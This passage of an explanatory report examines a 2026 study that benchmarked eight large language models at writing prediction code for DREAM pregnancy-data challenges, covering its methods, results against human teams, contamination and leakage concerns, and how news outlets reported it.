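# Reactions to the 2026 generative-AI preterm birth study and its implications for biomedical data science

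## What did the study test?

The 2026 generative-AI preterm birth study tested whether AI systems can write the code that researchers use to make predictions from pregnancy data. The paper, *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* (Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Cell Reports Medicine on February 17, 2026. The researchers work mainly at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Wayne State University in Detroit and New York University. They had each of eight large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that produce text or code in answer to a prompt, write programs for four prediction tasks. Two tasks were to predict how far a pregnancy had advanced, and two were to predict whether the baby would arrive too early. Human data scientists had already competed on these problems in open contests, so the researchers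 could compare the LLMs' results with human ones.

In the following months, journalists connected the study to questions about how soon medical discoveries might come and what might happen to people who analyze health data for a living.

### Preterm birth and the dating of pregnancy

A birth is preterm if it occurs before 37 completed weeks of pregnancy. About 11% of babies worldwide are born preterm. Tarca, Pataki and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing assessment of maternal blood multi-omics for predicting gestational age*, estimated that there were 14.9 million preterm births in 2010, and attributed about a million newborn deaths, 29% of the worldwide total, to complications of prematurity. Children who survive have a higher risk of motor, cognitive and behavioral impairments, especially if they were born before 32 weeks.

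Preterm birth is difficult to predict partly because it has many causes. In about a third of cases, doctors deliver the baby early because the mother has a condition such as preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) or because the fetus is growing poorly. The other two thirds are spontaneous, meaning that labor starts early or the membranes around the fetus rupture before labor begins. One set of biological markers is unlikely to predict them all. According to Tarca and colleagues, the two strongest known predictors of spontaneous preterm birth are a short cervix on a mid-pregnancy ultrasound and a previous spontaneous preterm birth, but the second can't be used in a first pregnancy. Vaginal progesterone, a hormone treatment, reduces births before 33 weeks by 45% among women with a short cervix, but Sarwal and colleagues know of no effective preventive treatment for anyone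 else. A better test would therefore mainly help doctors decide whom to watch closely and researchers choose whom to enroll in trials of new treatments.

Estimating gestational age, the number of weeks a pregnancy has advanced, is a separate but related problem, because a two-week dating error can make a 36-week birth look like a 38-week one. Doctors estimate it from the woman's memory of her last menstrual period, from ultrasound, or from both. Wayne State University's *WSU/PRB researchers lead preterm birth prediction challenge* (2019) explains that ultrasound can be costly and is less accurate after the first trimester, and that a wrong date can lead to unnecessary interventions. Sarwal and colleagues add that only 55.1% of women deliver within a week of their due date. Some of that spread must come from natural variation in the length of pregnancy, which better dating would not remove.

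### Three kinds of biological data

All four tasks use omics data, meaning measurements of thousands of molecules or microbes at once.

The first kind is gene activity in the mother's blood. Cells copy the genes they are using into RNA, and a laboratory chip can measure how much RNA each gene has produced. Biologists call the full set of measurements a transcriptome. It changes as pregnancy advances, and many of the genes whose activity changes belong to the immune system. A formula that reliably converts these measurements into weeks of pregnancy might lead to a cheap blood test.

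DNA methylation in the placenta is the second. Small chemical tags called methyl groups attach to DNA at particular sites and affect how active nearby genes are, without changing the genetic sequence. For each site, a chip measures the fraction of DNA copies that carry the tag, from 0 to 1. Average methylation in the placenta rises from the first trimester to the third, so the tags can serve as a clock. van Bömmel, Patel and Hoffmann (2025), in *Gestational Age prediction using CpG clusters in regularized regression*, a slide presentation by one of the competing teams, write the usual form of such a clock as a weighted sum:

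predicted age = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₚXₚ

Each X is the methylation at one site, and each β is a weight fitted to data from placentas of known age. The weights do not carry over well between tissues. Clocks built from umbilical cord blood misjudge the age of placentas, according to the review *Navigating the epigenetic landscape of gestational age*. A placental clock needs placental tissue, so it is used mainly in research. A placenta that looks older than its calendar age may be a sign of disease.

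The third kind of data describes the bacteria in the vagina. Researchers take a swab and sequence a gene that all bacteria carry in slightly different versions, to learn which bacteria are present and in what proportions. Earlier studies had found that women who delivered early were more likely to have a diverse bacterial community, or one not dominated by *Lactobacillus*. But these communities vary so much that any two people typically share less than half of their microbes at the finest level of detail (Golob, Oskotsky and colleagues, 2023, *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge*).

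In such data, the measurements can far outnumber the patients. The placental task has roughly 360,000 methylation sites per sample and about 2,000 training samples. With so many measurements, a computer can nearly always find some combination that fits the known outcomes by chance but fails on new patients. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it is the main reason for testing a model on data that was not used to build it.

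### How a DREAM challenge scores a model

DREAM (Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessments and Methods) is a long-running series of open scientific competitions. The organizers pose a prediction problem and release a training set of measurements and true outcomes, which teams use to build models. The organizers keep back the outcomes of a second group of samples, the test set, and rank the teams by how well their models predict those outcomes.

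Teams in the blood contest received the test measurements and submitted predictions, while teams in the microbiome contest submitted their programs, which the organizers ran on data the teams had never seen. Both contests allowed up to five submissions and counted the best one. The microbiome contest also had a public leaderboard, so teams could see how one submission scored before making the next. Teams in the placental contest had no feedback from the test set.

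Where the answer is a number of weeks, the score is the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (predicted − actual)² ]

Here n is the number of samples, and Σ means adding up over all of them. A lower RMSE is better. Suppose three blood samples come from weeks 20, 30 and 38, and a model predicts 21, 29 and 34. The errors are 1, −1 and −4 weeks. Their squares are 1, 1 and 16, which average 6, and the square root of 6 is about 2.4 weeks. The plain average of the error sizes would be 2 weeks. RMSE is higher because squaring gives extra weight to the largest error.

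Where the answer is yes or no, the score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of true cases a model catches against the share of non-cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging a case moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For example, if two women who delivered preterm have risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three who delivered at term have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six preterm–term pairs. The model ranks all of them correctly except 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

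AUROC is easy to confuse with accuracy, the share of people a model classifies correctly. UCSF's *Predicting Early Deliveries*, an article about the microbiome contest, reports AUROC scores as "accuracy" percentages. The two measures can differ widely. The contest's test set had 148 pregnancies, 13 of which ended before 32 weeks. A program that predicted no births before 32 weeks would be right 91% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

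### The three original contests

Adi Tarca of Wayne State University and Roberto Romero of the US National Institutes of Health led the first contest, the DREAM Preterm Birth Prediction Challenge, with partners at IBM Research, UCSF, Stanford and the University of Colorado. It opened on May 4, 2019, at a computational biology conference in Washington. In one half, teams had to estimate gestational age from the mother's blood, and in the other they had to predict preterm birth. For the gestational-age half, Tarca and colleagues had 735 blood samples from 149 pregnancies, some normal and some with complications. They put 367 samples in the training set and 368 in the test set, and kept each woman's samples in the same set so that no model was tested on a patient whose samples had been used to train it. In this half, 87 teams made 331 submissions, but only 37 teams described their methods in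 enough detail to qualify for the final ranking.

An international group led by Marina Sirota of UCSF ran the microbiome contest from July 5 to September 16, 2022. The training set combined nine earlier studies, with 3,578 samples from 1,268 women, of whom 417 delivered preterm, including 170 before 32 weeks (early preterm). Those studies had sequenced different stretches of the bacterial gene, so the organizers had to convert the results into a common format. The test set came from two unpublished collections, one from Wayne State and one from Stanford. Teams could predict preterm birth, early preterm birth, or both. For early preterm birth, the organizers left out test samples taken after 28 weeks, since a late sample would show that the pregnancy had lasted that long.

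UCSF reported in its earlier article that over 300 teams submitted models to this contest, but Gadye, in *AI Bots Accurately Analyze Big Data Set to Predict Preterm Birth*, the university's announcement of the 2026 study, wrote that more than 100 groups competed. Golob and colleagues give 318 teams in their abstract, with 148 submissions for one task and 121 for the other. In their results section, they call the 318 "participants" and count 136 and 110 submissions. Either way, there were fewer than 270 submissions in all, so 318 teams cannot each have submitted a model. The figure of over 300 most likely counts everyone who signed up, while the figure of more than 100 matches the number of submissions per task. Because a team could submit several times, the number of teams that entered a model may be well under 100.

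The contest data also had a flaw. Golob, Oskotsky and colleagues (2025) reported in a correction to *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* that 12 people had samples in both the training set and the test set. The samples were different, but a model could still have learned something about those people in training and used it in the test. The organizers have since removed the 12 from the test data, leaving 136 of the original 148.

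DREAM Challenges lists the third contest, the Placental Clock Challenge, also led by Adi Tarca, under June 3, 2024. Two placental clocks already existed. On the same independent data, the first, by Mayne and colleagues, was off by 2.6 weeks on average, and the second, by Lee and colleagues in 2019, by 0.96 weeks. DREAM Challenges asked entrants to improve on them with more training samples and newer chips that read more sites. *Placental epigenetic clocks derived from crowdsourcing* (Bhatti, Sufriyana and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data were 1,842 placental samples from public sources and the test data were 384 placentas that the organizers measured themselves. The challenge was partly meant to check earlier reports that placentas age too fast in preeclampsia, which would require a clock without errors of its own at particular stages of pregnancy.

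### The design of the 2026 experiment

Sarwal and colleagues took four tasks from these contests. They did not use the preterm birth half of the blood contest, so only the two bacterial tasks concern the condition the study became known for. The sample sizes below are from the original contests, before the correction.

| Task | Data | What the model predicts | Training set | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
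| Q1 | Gene activity in the mother's blood | Gestational age | 367 samples | 368 samples | RMSE |
| Q2 | DNA methylation in the placenta | Gestational age | 1,842 placentas | 384 placentas | RMSE |
| Q3A | Vaginal bacteria | Birth before 37 weeks | 1,268 women | 148 women | AUROC |
| Q3B | Vaginal bacteria | Birth before 32 weeks | 1,268 women | 148 women | AUROC |

The study tested eight LLMs. Four were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini-high (o3-mini on its high reasoning setting), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The other four were Llama, Phi-4, Qwen and a distilled (smaller) version of DeepSeek. These appear to be the smaller models that the team ran on its own computer, while it used the larger ones over the internet. A preprint of the paper, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Predictive Modeling in Biomedical Research*, came out in July 2025.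 The best-known of the eight models date from 2024 and January 2025, so they were at least a year old when the journal published the study.

For each of three datasets, the researchers asked each of eight LLMs for one program in R, a language built for statistics, and one in Python, a general-purpose language widely used in machine learning. This produced 48 code files. The bacterial data was used for two tasks, so there were 64 combinations of model, task and language to score.

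The prompts specified the type of data and where to find it, the number of measurements per sample, what to predict, which samples were for training and which for testing, and whether to report RMSE or AUROC. They also included a request for a graph of the results. The LLM still had to load the files, match the measurements to the right patients, and choose a statistical method and software packages. For the blood data, it also had to fetch the files from the Gene Expression Omnibus, a public repository, and extract the gestational ages from the accompanying records. The experiment therefore tested whether an LLM could turn an expert's specification into a working analysis. People had already chosen the question, collected and harmonized the data, and decided what would count as a fair test.

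The researchers also simplified the bacterial tasks. Many women in the original contest had given several samples during pregnancy, and human teams could use all of them, along with measures of bacterial diversity and other data. The researchers gave the LLMs the relative abundance of each microbe at a single time point.

The researchers prompted each LLM only once, an approach known as single-shot prompting. They did not give it error messages or let it revise its code. They left the settings that control randomness at their defaults. Because an LLM can give a different answer each time, they later repeated the whole exercise three times with o3-mini-high, but not with the other seven LLMs.

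They then ran all the code on one Linux machine, where they had already installed every package the programs called for. They made only two kinds of edit. They disabled lines that tried to install packages, so that every program ran in the same environment, and they added lines to working programs to save the individual predictions for the paper's figures. They did not fix bugs, so even an error that a human programmer might correct in a minute, such as a misspelled column name or a call to a nonexistent package, counted as a failure.

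Two of the authors, with expertise in R and Python, reviewed the output. Each task in each language was worth up to five points:

- one point for loading the data and putting them in usable form
- two points for fitting a model, applying it to the test set and calculating the score
- one point for drawing the graph
- one point for accuracy close to the best for that task, within 0.1 weeks of RMSE or 0.02 of AUROC

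The maximum score was 40, across four tasks and two programming languages. Four of every five points were for code that ran. The fifth depended on how a program's predictions compared with those of the best LLM-written program, so an LLM could earn full marks on a task where all of them predicted poorly. The points only ranked the LLMs against one another. To compare them with people, the researchers took the best LLM-written model on each task, compared it with the median and top teams in the original contest, and ran statistical tests on the difference from the top team.

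Gadye highlighted how young two of the researchers were: Reuben Sarwal, a master's student at UCSF, and Victor Tarca, a student at Huron High School in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The paper's list of contributions credits them and Claire Dubin of UCSF with the investigation. It credits the idea to the three senior authors, Sirota, Adi Tarca and Tomiko Oskotsky of UCSF, and the methods to those three together with Gaurav Bhatti and Gustavo Stolovitzky. All five had co-written at least one of the three papers on the original contests, and Sirota, Adi Tarca and Stolovitzky had co-written all of them. The people who designed the test therefore knew the data, and how an analysis of it could go wrong, about as well as anyone could.

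## How well did the AI-written models perform against the human teams?

On three of the four tasks, the best LLM-written program was about as accurate as the middle-ranked human team. On the fourth, estimating gestational age from the placenta, it was more accurate than the winning team. However, about two in three attempts across all eight LLMs ended in an error.

### Which programs ran

| LLM | Tasks completed in R | Tasks completed in Python | Score out of 40 |
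|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 23 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 19 |
| Llama, Phi-4, Qwen, distilled DeepSeek | 0 of 4 each | 0 of 4 each | 0 each |

Sarwal and colleagues report that, among the four LLMs that completed at least one task, R code succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts and Python code in 7 of 16. Across all eight LLMs, R code succeeded in 14 of 32 attempts and Python code in 7 of 32.

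The failures were ordinary programming errors. Some programs tried to load packages that do not exist. Others referred to variables that were not in the data, never joined the measurements to the patient records, or had mistakes in the commands that fit a model or draw a graph.

No LLM completed the blood task in Python. The programs either could not download the files from the Gene Expression Omnibus or could not extract the gestational ages from the records. R users have Bioconductor, a free collection of biology packages whose manuals include worked examples of this step. In their preprint, Sarwal and colleagues attributed R's higher success rate to Bioconductor, but that can only be part of the reason. Excluding the blood task, the four successful LLMs still completed 11 of 12 attempts in R and 7 of 12 in Python.

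The successful LLMs took between a few seconds and two minutes to write a program. Most programs were about a page long, with comments explaining the steps. Gadye estimates that an experienced programmer would need a few hours to a few days. Sarwal and colleagues also mention the three months that contest teams had, but that deadline doesn't show how many hours the teams worked. The LLM-written placental programs ran for a few hours, compared with dozens of hours for the top three teams' models.

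When the researchers repeated the exercise three times with o3-mini-high, its success rate was again 87.5%, or seven tasks in eight. Its accuracy varied because it sometimes chose a different type of model or tuned it differently. The original score matched the average of the repeats on five of the seven completed tasks, and was better on one and worse on another. The original results for o3-mini-high were therefore not due to luck. But the researchers did not repeat the exercise with GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1, which wrote the programs that beat the human winners on the placental task.

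### Accuracy on the four tasks

The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed between the best LLM and the top team if the two were equally accurate.

| Task | Score | Best LLM | Median team | Top team | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestational age from the mother's blood | RMSE in weeks (lower is better) | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 | below 0.001 |
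| Gestational age from the placenta | RMSE in weeks (lower is better) | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 | 0.02 |
| Preterm birth from vaginal bacteria | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Early preterm birth from vaginal bacteria | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.008 |

In the July 2025 preprint, Sarwal and colleagues wrote that the top LLM "matched or exceeded top-performing teams" from the contests, which was wrong for at least two of the four tasks. In the published paper, they instead claim that the best LLM-written models matched or exceeded the median team on all four tasks and beat the top team on one. The LLMs were slightly behind the median team on two tasks, but the claim fits the numbers if very small differences count as ties.

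An AUROC of 0.57 is only slightly better than guessing. Given one woman who delivered preterm and one who delivered at term, the model would assign the higher risk to the one who delivered preterm 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The original test set had only 60 preterm and 88 term births, so the margin of error is about 0.1 in either direction by a standard approximation, and the true value could easily be 0.5. The 0.59 for early preterm birth is even less certain, because only 13 women in the test set delivered that early.

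The median human team scored 0.58 on both bacterial tasks, which is also little better than guessing, so matching it is weak evidence of an LLM's skill. On preterm birth, the top team scored 0.11 higher than the best LLM. The test set was too small to rule out chance as the reason for that gap (p = 0.08), but this does not show that the LLM was as good as the top team.

The top teams' scores in the 2026 study mostly agree with the original reports. Tarca and colleagues also give 4.5 weeks for the blood contest. For the placental contest, *rplec* (2025), a preprint describing what appears to be the winning team's software, gives an RMSE of 1.245 weeks on the test set. The dataset record *Placental DNA methylation in normal and complicated pregnancies* (2025) lists the top model's error as 0.99 weeks, but that is the average size of the errors, not the RMSE. For preterm birth, Golob and colleagues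 report an AUROC of 0.688, close to the 2026 study's 0.68.

For early preterm birth, Golob and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.868 for the winner, while Sarwal and colleagues report 0.92 for the top team. Neither paper explains the difference. Golob and colleagues averaged each model's score over 1,000 random resamplings of the test set, which would not normally shift a score by 0.05. Sarwal and colleagues may have recalculated the score after the organizers removed the 12 people who were in both the training and test sets. With only 13 early preterm births, losing even one or two could change the AUROC noticeably. The LLMs scored far below both figures.

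### Why a simple method won the placental task

The best LLM-written placental model came from GPT-4o and used ridge regression, a standard statistical method from long before LLMs. It predicts age with the usual weighted sum of methylation values and differs from ordinary regression in how it chooses the weights. The program looks for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − β₁xᵢ₁ − … − βₚxᵢₚ)² + λ(β₁² + β₂² + … + βₚ²)

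Here yᵢ is the true gestational age of placenta i, xᵢ₁ to xᵢₚ are its methylation values at p sites, and the βs are the weights. The first term is the total squared error on the training data. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Analysts usually choose λ by fitting the model to part of the training data and checking its predictions on the rest.

The penalty guards against overfitting. With about 350,000 weights and fewer than 2,000 placentas, countless sets of weights fit the training data perfectly.

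Suppose two sites always have the same reading in the training data. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 then give the same predictions as weights of 101 and −100, because both pairs add up to 1. If measurement noise makes the readings 0.50 and 0.52 in a new placenta, the small weights give a sensible 0.51, but the large ones give −1.5. Ridge regression avoids the large weights because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 20,201 for the large pair and 0.5 for the small one.

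Ridge regression suits placental data because methylation at many sites changes together as pregnancy advances. Each site carries a little information about gestational age and a lot of noise. The method spreads the weight over all the sites, so much of the noise cancels out.

It is also fast, even with this many sites. If X is the table of methylation values, with one row per placenta, and each column and the ages have been centered on zero, the solution is:

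β = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix to invert has one row and one column per placenta, or about 3.4 million entries for 1,842 samples. The more familiar form of the solution requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per site, which would have over 100 billion entries.

Sarwal and colleagues describe the top human team's model as a series of random forests, each using thousands of methylation sites. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random selection of the data. Each tree sorts samples using yes-or-no questions, such as whether methylation at a certain site is above 0.4, and predicts the average age of the training samples that end up in the same group. Forests are good at finding thresholds and combinations of factors but are less suited to steady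 trends, which they approximate in steps.

The winning team describes its model differently. According to *rplec*, the team used "elastic regression", apparently meaning elastic net, a relative of ridge regression. The model needed 10,433 sites and had three stages. It first estimated gestational age from normal pregnancies, then corrected the estimate using pregnancies with conditions that lead to early delivery, and finally corrected it again according to the estimated age. A later version of the abstract adds that the team reduced its "large and complex" model to simple addition with almost no change in its predictions. That would be easy with a weighted sum but very hard with a random forest, so the team's own description is probably right.

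If so, the LLMs did not win by choosing regression over random forests, because the top human teams had also chosen regression. van Bömmel and colleagues, who came second, used an elastic net, which replaces the ridge penalty with a mixture:

λ[α Σⱼ|βⱼ| + (1 − α) ½ Σⱼβⱼ²]

With α = 0 this is the ridge penalty, apart from a factor of one half. With α = 1 it is the lasso, which keeps only some of the sites by setting many weights to exactly zero. In van Bömmel and colleagues' tests, the elastic net did better than a more complex method, the Gaussian process. *Placental epigenetic clocks* (Lee, Choufani and colleagues, 2019) had used an elastic net for the same purpose five years before the contest. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 therefore used methods from a family that specialists were already using.

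The models differed more in how many sites they kept. Van Bömmel and colleagues grouped related sites into clusters, and one version of their model used only 434 sites. The Leibniz Institute on Aging's press release *FLI Team Achieves Success in International DREAM Challenge on Placental Aging* (2024) gives the team's accuracy as 1.3 weeks. The winning team used 10,433 sites and had an error of 1.24 weeks, while GPT-4o's program used about 350,000 and had an error of 1.12 weeks. Keeping every site may have helped, but the models also differed in other ways. The human winners had looked up which training pregnancies had complications, which was public information but not part of the contest data. The LLMs' simpler model had a lower error without that information.

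The gap between GPT-4o's program and the winning team was 0.12 weeks, or about 20 hours, a tenth of the gap between the winning team and the median team. The placental task is stronger evidence that a standard method, correctly applied, can beat most contest entries than that LLMs can outdo the best specialists.

DeepSeek R1's Python program also beat the winning team, so the result does not depend on one LLM. The programming language does seem to matter. When GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 wrote R code for the same task, neither program earned the point for accuracy, which means both had errors more than 0.1 weeks larger than the best. Sarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to Python's efficient tools for fitting models with very many variables.

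### Was the comparison fair?

The human teams had several advantages, the largest of which was probably fuller data for the bacterial tasks. The researchers had simplified these data for the LLMs. The teams had repeated samples, diversity measures, a classification of each sample by type of bacterial community, the week of collection, and information such as the woman's race. The University of Wisconsin–Madison team, which won the preterm birth task, combined each woman's samples and gave more weight to later ones.

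The extra data may explain much of the gap on early preterm birth. According to Golob and colleagues, the winning team on that task used a basic random forest with the software's default settings. An LLM could easily write that code, so the team's score of 0.87 must have come largely from the model's inputs. It is hard to say which data mattered most. Removing the week of collection lowered the winner's score only to 0.844. Another team made quite accurate predictions using only bacterial composition, with the bacteria grouped by how closely they are related. Repeated samples, or a better way of grouping the bacteria, might therefore account for more of the gap than the additional types of data.

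Human teams also had more tries. In the blood and bacterial contests, feedback on earlier submissions let teams make real improvements, but keeping the best submission also rewarded luck, especially with few cases in the test set. The placental contest, which gave no such feedback, was the most even of the four comparisons.

In other respects, the LLMs had an easier task. According to Gadye, the researchers carefully phrased the prompts so that the AI would approach the data as the contest teams had. The data also had no missing values. Teams in the bacterial contest, by contrast, did not know how many samples each woman in the test set would have or when she had given them. Sarwal and colleagues expect LLMs to do worse on models more complex than the ones requested in the study.

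The "best LLM" for the placenta was the one with the highest test score among six programs that ran, and a winner chosen this way will usually look better than it really is. This does not favor the LLMs in the comparison with the top human team, which also came first on the test set, and from a larger field. It does favor them in the comparison with the median human team. A researcher who had picked one of the eight LLMs and one of the two languages at random would have had a working placental program only 6 times in 16. However, the human median also leaves out people who signed up and never submitted anything.

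The placental win is also statistically weaker than the two clear human wins. The researchers made four comparisons with top teams, and each added a chance of a false positive. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.0125. The human wins on blood and early preterm birth would meet that threshold, but the placental result (p = 0.02) would not.

The two dating tasks are the fairest test of skill because both sides worked from much the same measurements. The LLMs won one but lost the blood task to a team that also used ridge regression. Tarca and colleagues report that this team first combined the activity of 6,106 genes into fewer variables. The team's advantage most likely came from preparing the data well and from feedback on earlier submissions.

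### Could the LLMs have seen the answers?

An LLM might do well on a published contest because its training text included the solutions, which researchers call contamination. Whether this happened here is unknown, because Sarwal and colleagues do not report a test for it and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what these LLMs were trained on. The publication dates make contamination more likely for some tasks than for others.

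The blood contest carries the greatest risk. Its results came out in June 2021, when Wayne State University announced that the algorithms were available under an open-source license. The bacterial contest's results followed in December 2023, with public code for the leading models and public data that included the birth outcomes. All four successful LLMs were released later, in 2024 or January 2025.

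The placental contest is much less concerning. The winning team's preprint is dated February 8, 2025, and the record for the test data is dated July 10, 2025, the same month as the LLM study's preprint. The LLMs had very probably finished training before the test data became public. They could have learned from older papers that this kind of regression works well for placental clocks, but a human expert would know that too.

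The results are also evidence against contamination as the main explanation. The LLMs did best on the task where they were least likely to have seen the answers, and lost clearly on two where the solutions were already public. Remembering a published solution could have helped the LLMs choose a method, but it would not have supplied the predictions, because their programs still had to learn from the training data.

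Data leakage is a separate problem that occurs when information from the test set is used to build a model, making the model look more accurate than it is. A common cause is choosing the most promising variables using all the samples, before splitting the samples into training and test sets. Suppose 360,000 methylation sites had no connection with gestational age. About 360 of them would still pass a one-in-a-thousand significance test by chance. If the test samples were used to select those sites, the chance patterns would appear in the test samples too, and a model with no predictive value would seem to work.

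The LLMs had more opportunity than the contest teams to leak information between the training and test sets. The organizers hid the test outcomes from the teams, but the LLM-written programs needed them to calculate their own scores. Sarwal and colleagues found that none of the four successful LLMs wrote code with this leakage. Leakage matters most for users who cannot read code, because a program with leakage still runs without errors and reports a high score.

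The evidence comes from a small number of working programs, all written from prompts that specified which samples were for training and which were for testing. It does not show how often LLMs would keep training and testing samples separate if a user gave them a dataset and asked for a prediction model without specifying the split.

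## How did the news report the study, and how accurate was it?

Most news articles about the study reworded a single press release, which Gadye wrote for UCSF. Gadye reported that four of the eight LLMs had failed, but not which task the AI had won or how weak its preterm birth predictions were. Articles that relied on the release therefore gave readers the impression that AI had beaten people at predicting preterm birth. Three outlets correctly named placental dating as the AI's one win, but none of them mentioned that the preterm birth models were only slightly better than guessing.

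### The press release

UCSF published its press release on February 17, 2026, the day the paper appeared, under the headline "AI Bots Accurately Analyze Big Data Set to Predict Preterm Birth". A site that distributes press releases carried nearly the same text under a different headline, *With the right prompts, AI chatbots analyze big data accurately* (2026). The second headline suits the study better because it mentions the prompts and leaves out preterm birth. "Accurately" is still generous in both, because about two in three attempts ended in an error.

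Gadye began by saying that the AI tools worked "orders of magnitude faster" than teams of computer scientists and "in some cases better". The next sentence described the task as predicting preterm birth, so a reader would conclude that AI had sometimes predicted it better than people did. Gadye later explained that two of the three contests were about estimating the stage of pregnancy, but never identified the one in which the AI did better.

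The release also has no accuracy figures and does not name any of the eight LLMs. A journalist who read nothing else could not have learned that the preterm birth models barely worked, or that the LLMs were at least a year old. The links at the bottom of UCSF's page would not have helped much, because two of the labels are swapped. The blood contest's paper actually appeared in Cell Reports Medicine and the placental contest's in iScience.

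Gadye did include cautions in the release. It calls the study an "early test", mentions twice that only four of the eight tools were useful, warns scientists to watch for misleading results, and describes the technology as "no replacement for human expertise". Most articles that reworded the release kept these points, usually near the end.

### How the story spread

The science news site SciTechDaily published *AI Chatbots Just Outperformed Human Teams in Analyzing Medical Data* (2026) the same day. The article lists the University of California, San Francisco as its author and follows the release almost paragraph by paragraph, but the headline and opening are new. According to the opening, the AI tools "stunned researchers" by building accurate models of preterm birth, but neither the release nor the paper describes researchers as stunned.

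Creati.ai, a site that covers AI products, followed on February 21 with *Generative AI Accelerates Medical Discovery* (2026), which calls the study a "landmark demonstration". On February 24 the New Zealand business site B2B News published a short version, *Medical research productivity upgraded by generative AI, study says* (2026). Digital Journal published *Generative AI beats human research teams for analysing pregnancy data* by Tim Sandle, a microbiologist who edits its science news. His article also follows the order of the release and adds no new reporting.

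The financial news site ZeroHedge published an article that went beyond the press release. The blog Awesome Capital reposted it on February 23 as *AI Beats Human Research Teams At Crunching Medical Data* (2026), with a link to the original and a credit to another site, Capital.news. Somebody involved must have read the paper, because the reposted text has many details that are in the paper but not in the release, such as the 360,000 methylation measurements, the use of ridge regression and the greater success of R code.

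The same is true of ScienceBlog's *With Right Prompts, AI Can Analyze Big Data Accurately*. Its writer took the quotations from the release and most of the findings from the paper.

On April 6, seven weeks after the paper came out, Live Science published Patrick Sullivan's *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find*, the only article in the group with new interviews. Sullivan spoke to Marina Sirota, one of the study's senior authors, and quoted three researchers who were not involved in the study.

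| Outlet | Main source | Task on which AI beat the top team | New interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTechDaily | Release | Not named | None |
| B2B News | Release | Not named | None |
| Digital Journal | Release | Not named | None |
| ZeroHedge, reposted by Awesome Capital | Paper | Placental dating | None |
| ScienceBlog | Paper and release | Placental dating | None |
| Live Science | Paper and interviews | Placental dating, credited to the wrong LLM | Sirota and three outside researchers |

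### Faster discovery or a warning to analysts

Most outlets presented the study as good news for patients. This framing began with the release, where Sirota said the faster analysis "couldn't come sooner for patients who need help now". Gadye added that a quicker path from data to discovery could lead to more reliable tests for preterm birth. SciTechDaily opened with the broader claim that AI could "dramatically accelerate medical discoveries and improve care for vulnerable newborns". *Generative AI Accelerates Medical Discovery* went further, calling the future tests "life-saving".

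ZeroHedge opened its article with a one-sentence warning about jobs, saying that whatever readers think of AI, people who analyze complex medical data for a living "might want to pay attention". The rest is mostly a fairly detailed account of the experiment, with no evidence on hiring, pay or layoffs. It also includes the hopeful point that better models could help doctors identify risky pregnancies earlier.

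Both readings rest on the claim that AI can now do work that used to take skilled people a long time. In the release, Adi Tarca said that researchers with little data science training "won't always need to form wide collaborations" or spend hours fixing code. That remark fits either reading, because it describes an opportunity for medical researchers without a programmer but might mean fewer invitations for programmers to collaborate. ScienceBlog took a position between the two, concluding that AI won't replace the specialist but could help a capable non-specialist get started.

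Both readings depend on how well the AI performed and how much time it saved, so errors on those two points matter more than a headline's tone.

### Did AI beat people at predicting preterm birth?

The AI outperformed the top teams at estimating gestational age from the placenta. On both preterm birth tasks, however, the best LLM-written models scored below the top teams and only slightly better than guessing.

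The headlines in SciTechDaily and Digital Journal refer to analyzing "medical data" and "pregnancy data", and AI did beat the top team on one set of pregnancy data, but the articles themselves are misleading. SciTechDaily reported in its first sentence that the AI built "accurate preterm birth prediction models" and sometimes outperformed people. In Digital Journal, Sandle wrote that the challenge was to predict preterm birth, a few lines after reporting that AI had matched or outperformed human teams. Neither article mentions that the winning model estimated the age of a placenta, which a doctor normally can't examine until after the birth.

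ZeroHedge, ScienceBlog and Live Science all correctly identified the task on which the AI beat the top human team. ScienceBlog gave the most complete account. It included both error figures, 1.12 weeks for the AI and 1.24 weeks for the top team, and reported that people "still came out on top overall" on the other three tasks. It also listed some advantages the human teams had, such as extra data and several submissions.

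None of the three reported how good the preterm birth models were. ZeroHedge described the AI's results on the other tasks as "solidly competitive" because they were close to the median team's. That is fair for the blood task, but on the two bacterial tasks the median team was close to guessing, which a reader couldn't know without at least one AUROC score. Live Science said that the LLMs had helped junior researchers write "very accurate code" and gave no scores.

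Live Science also explained that accuracy in machine learning means the number of correct predictions divided by the total. This definition is correct, but the study did not use that measure. A reader relying on the definition might reasonably assume that the models had identified most preterm births correctly.

### Was there a direct contest between people and AI?

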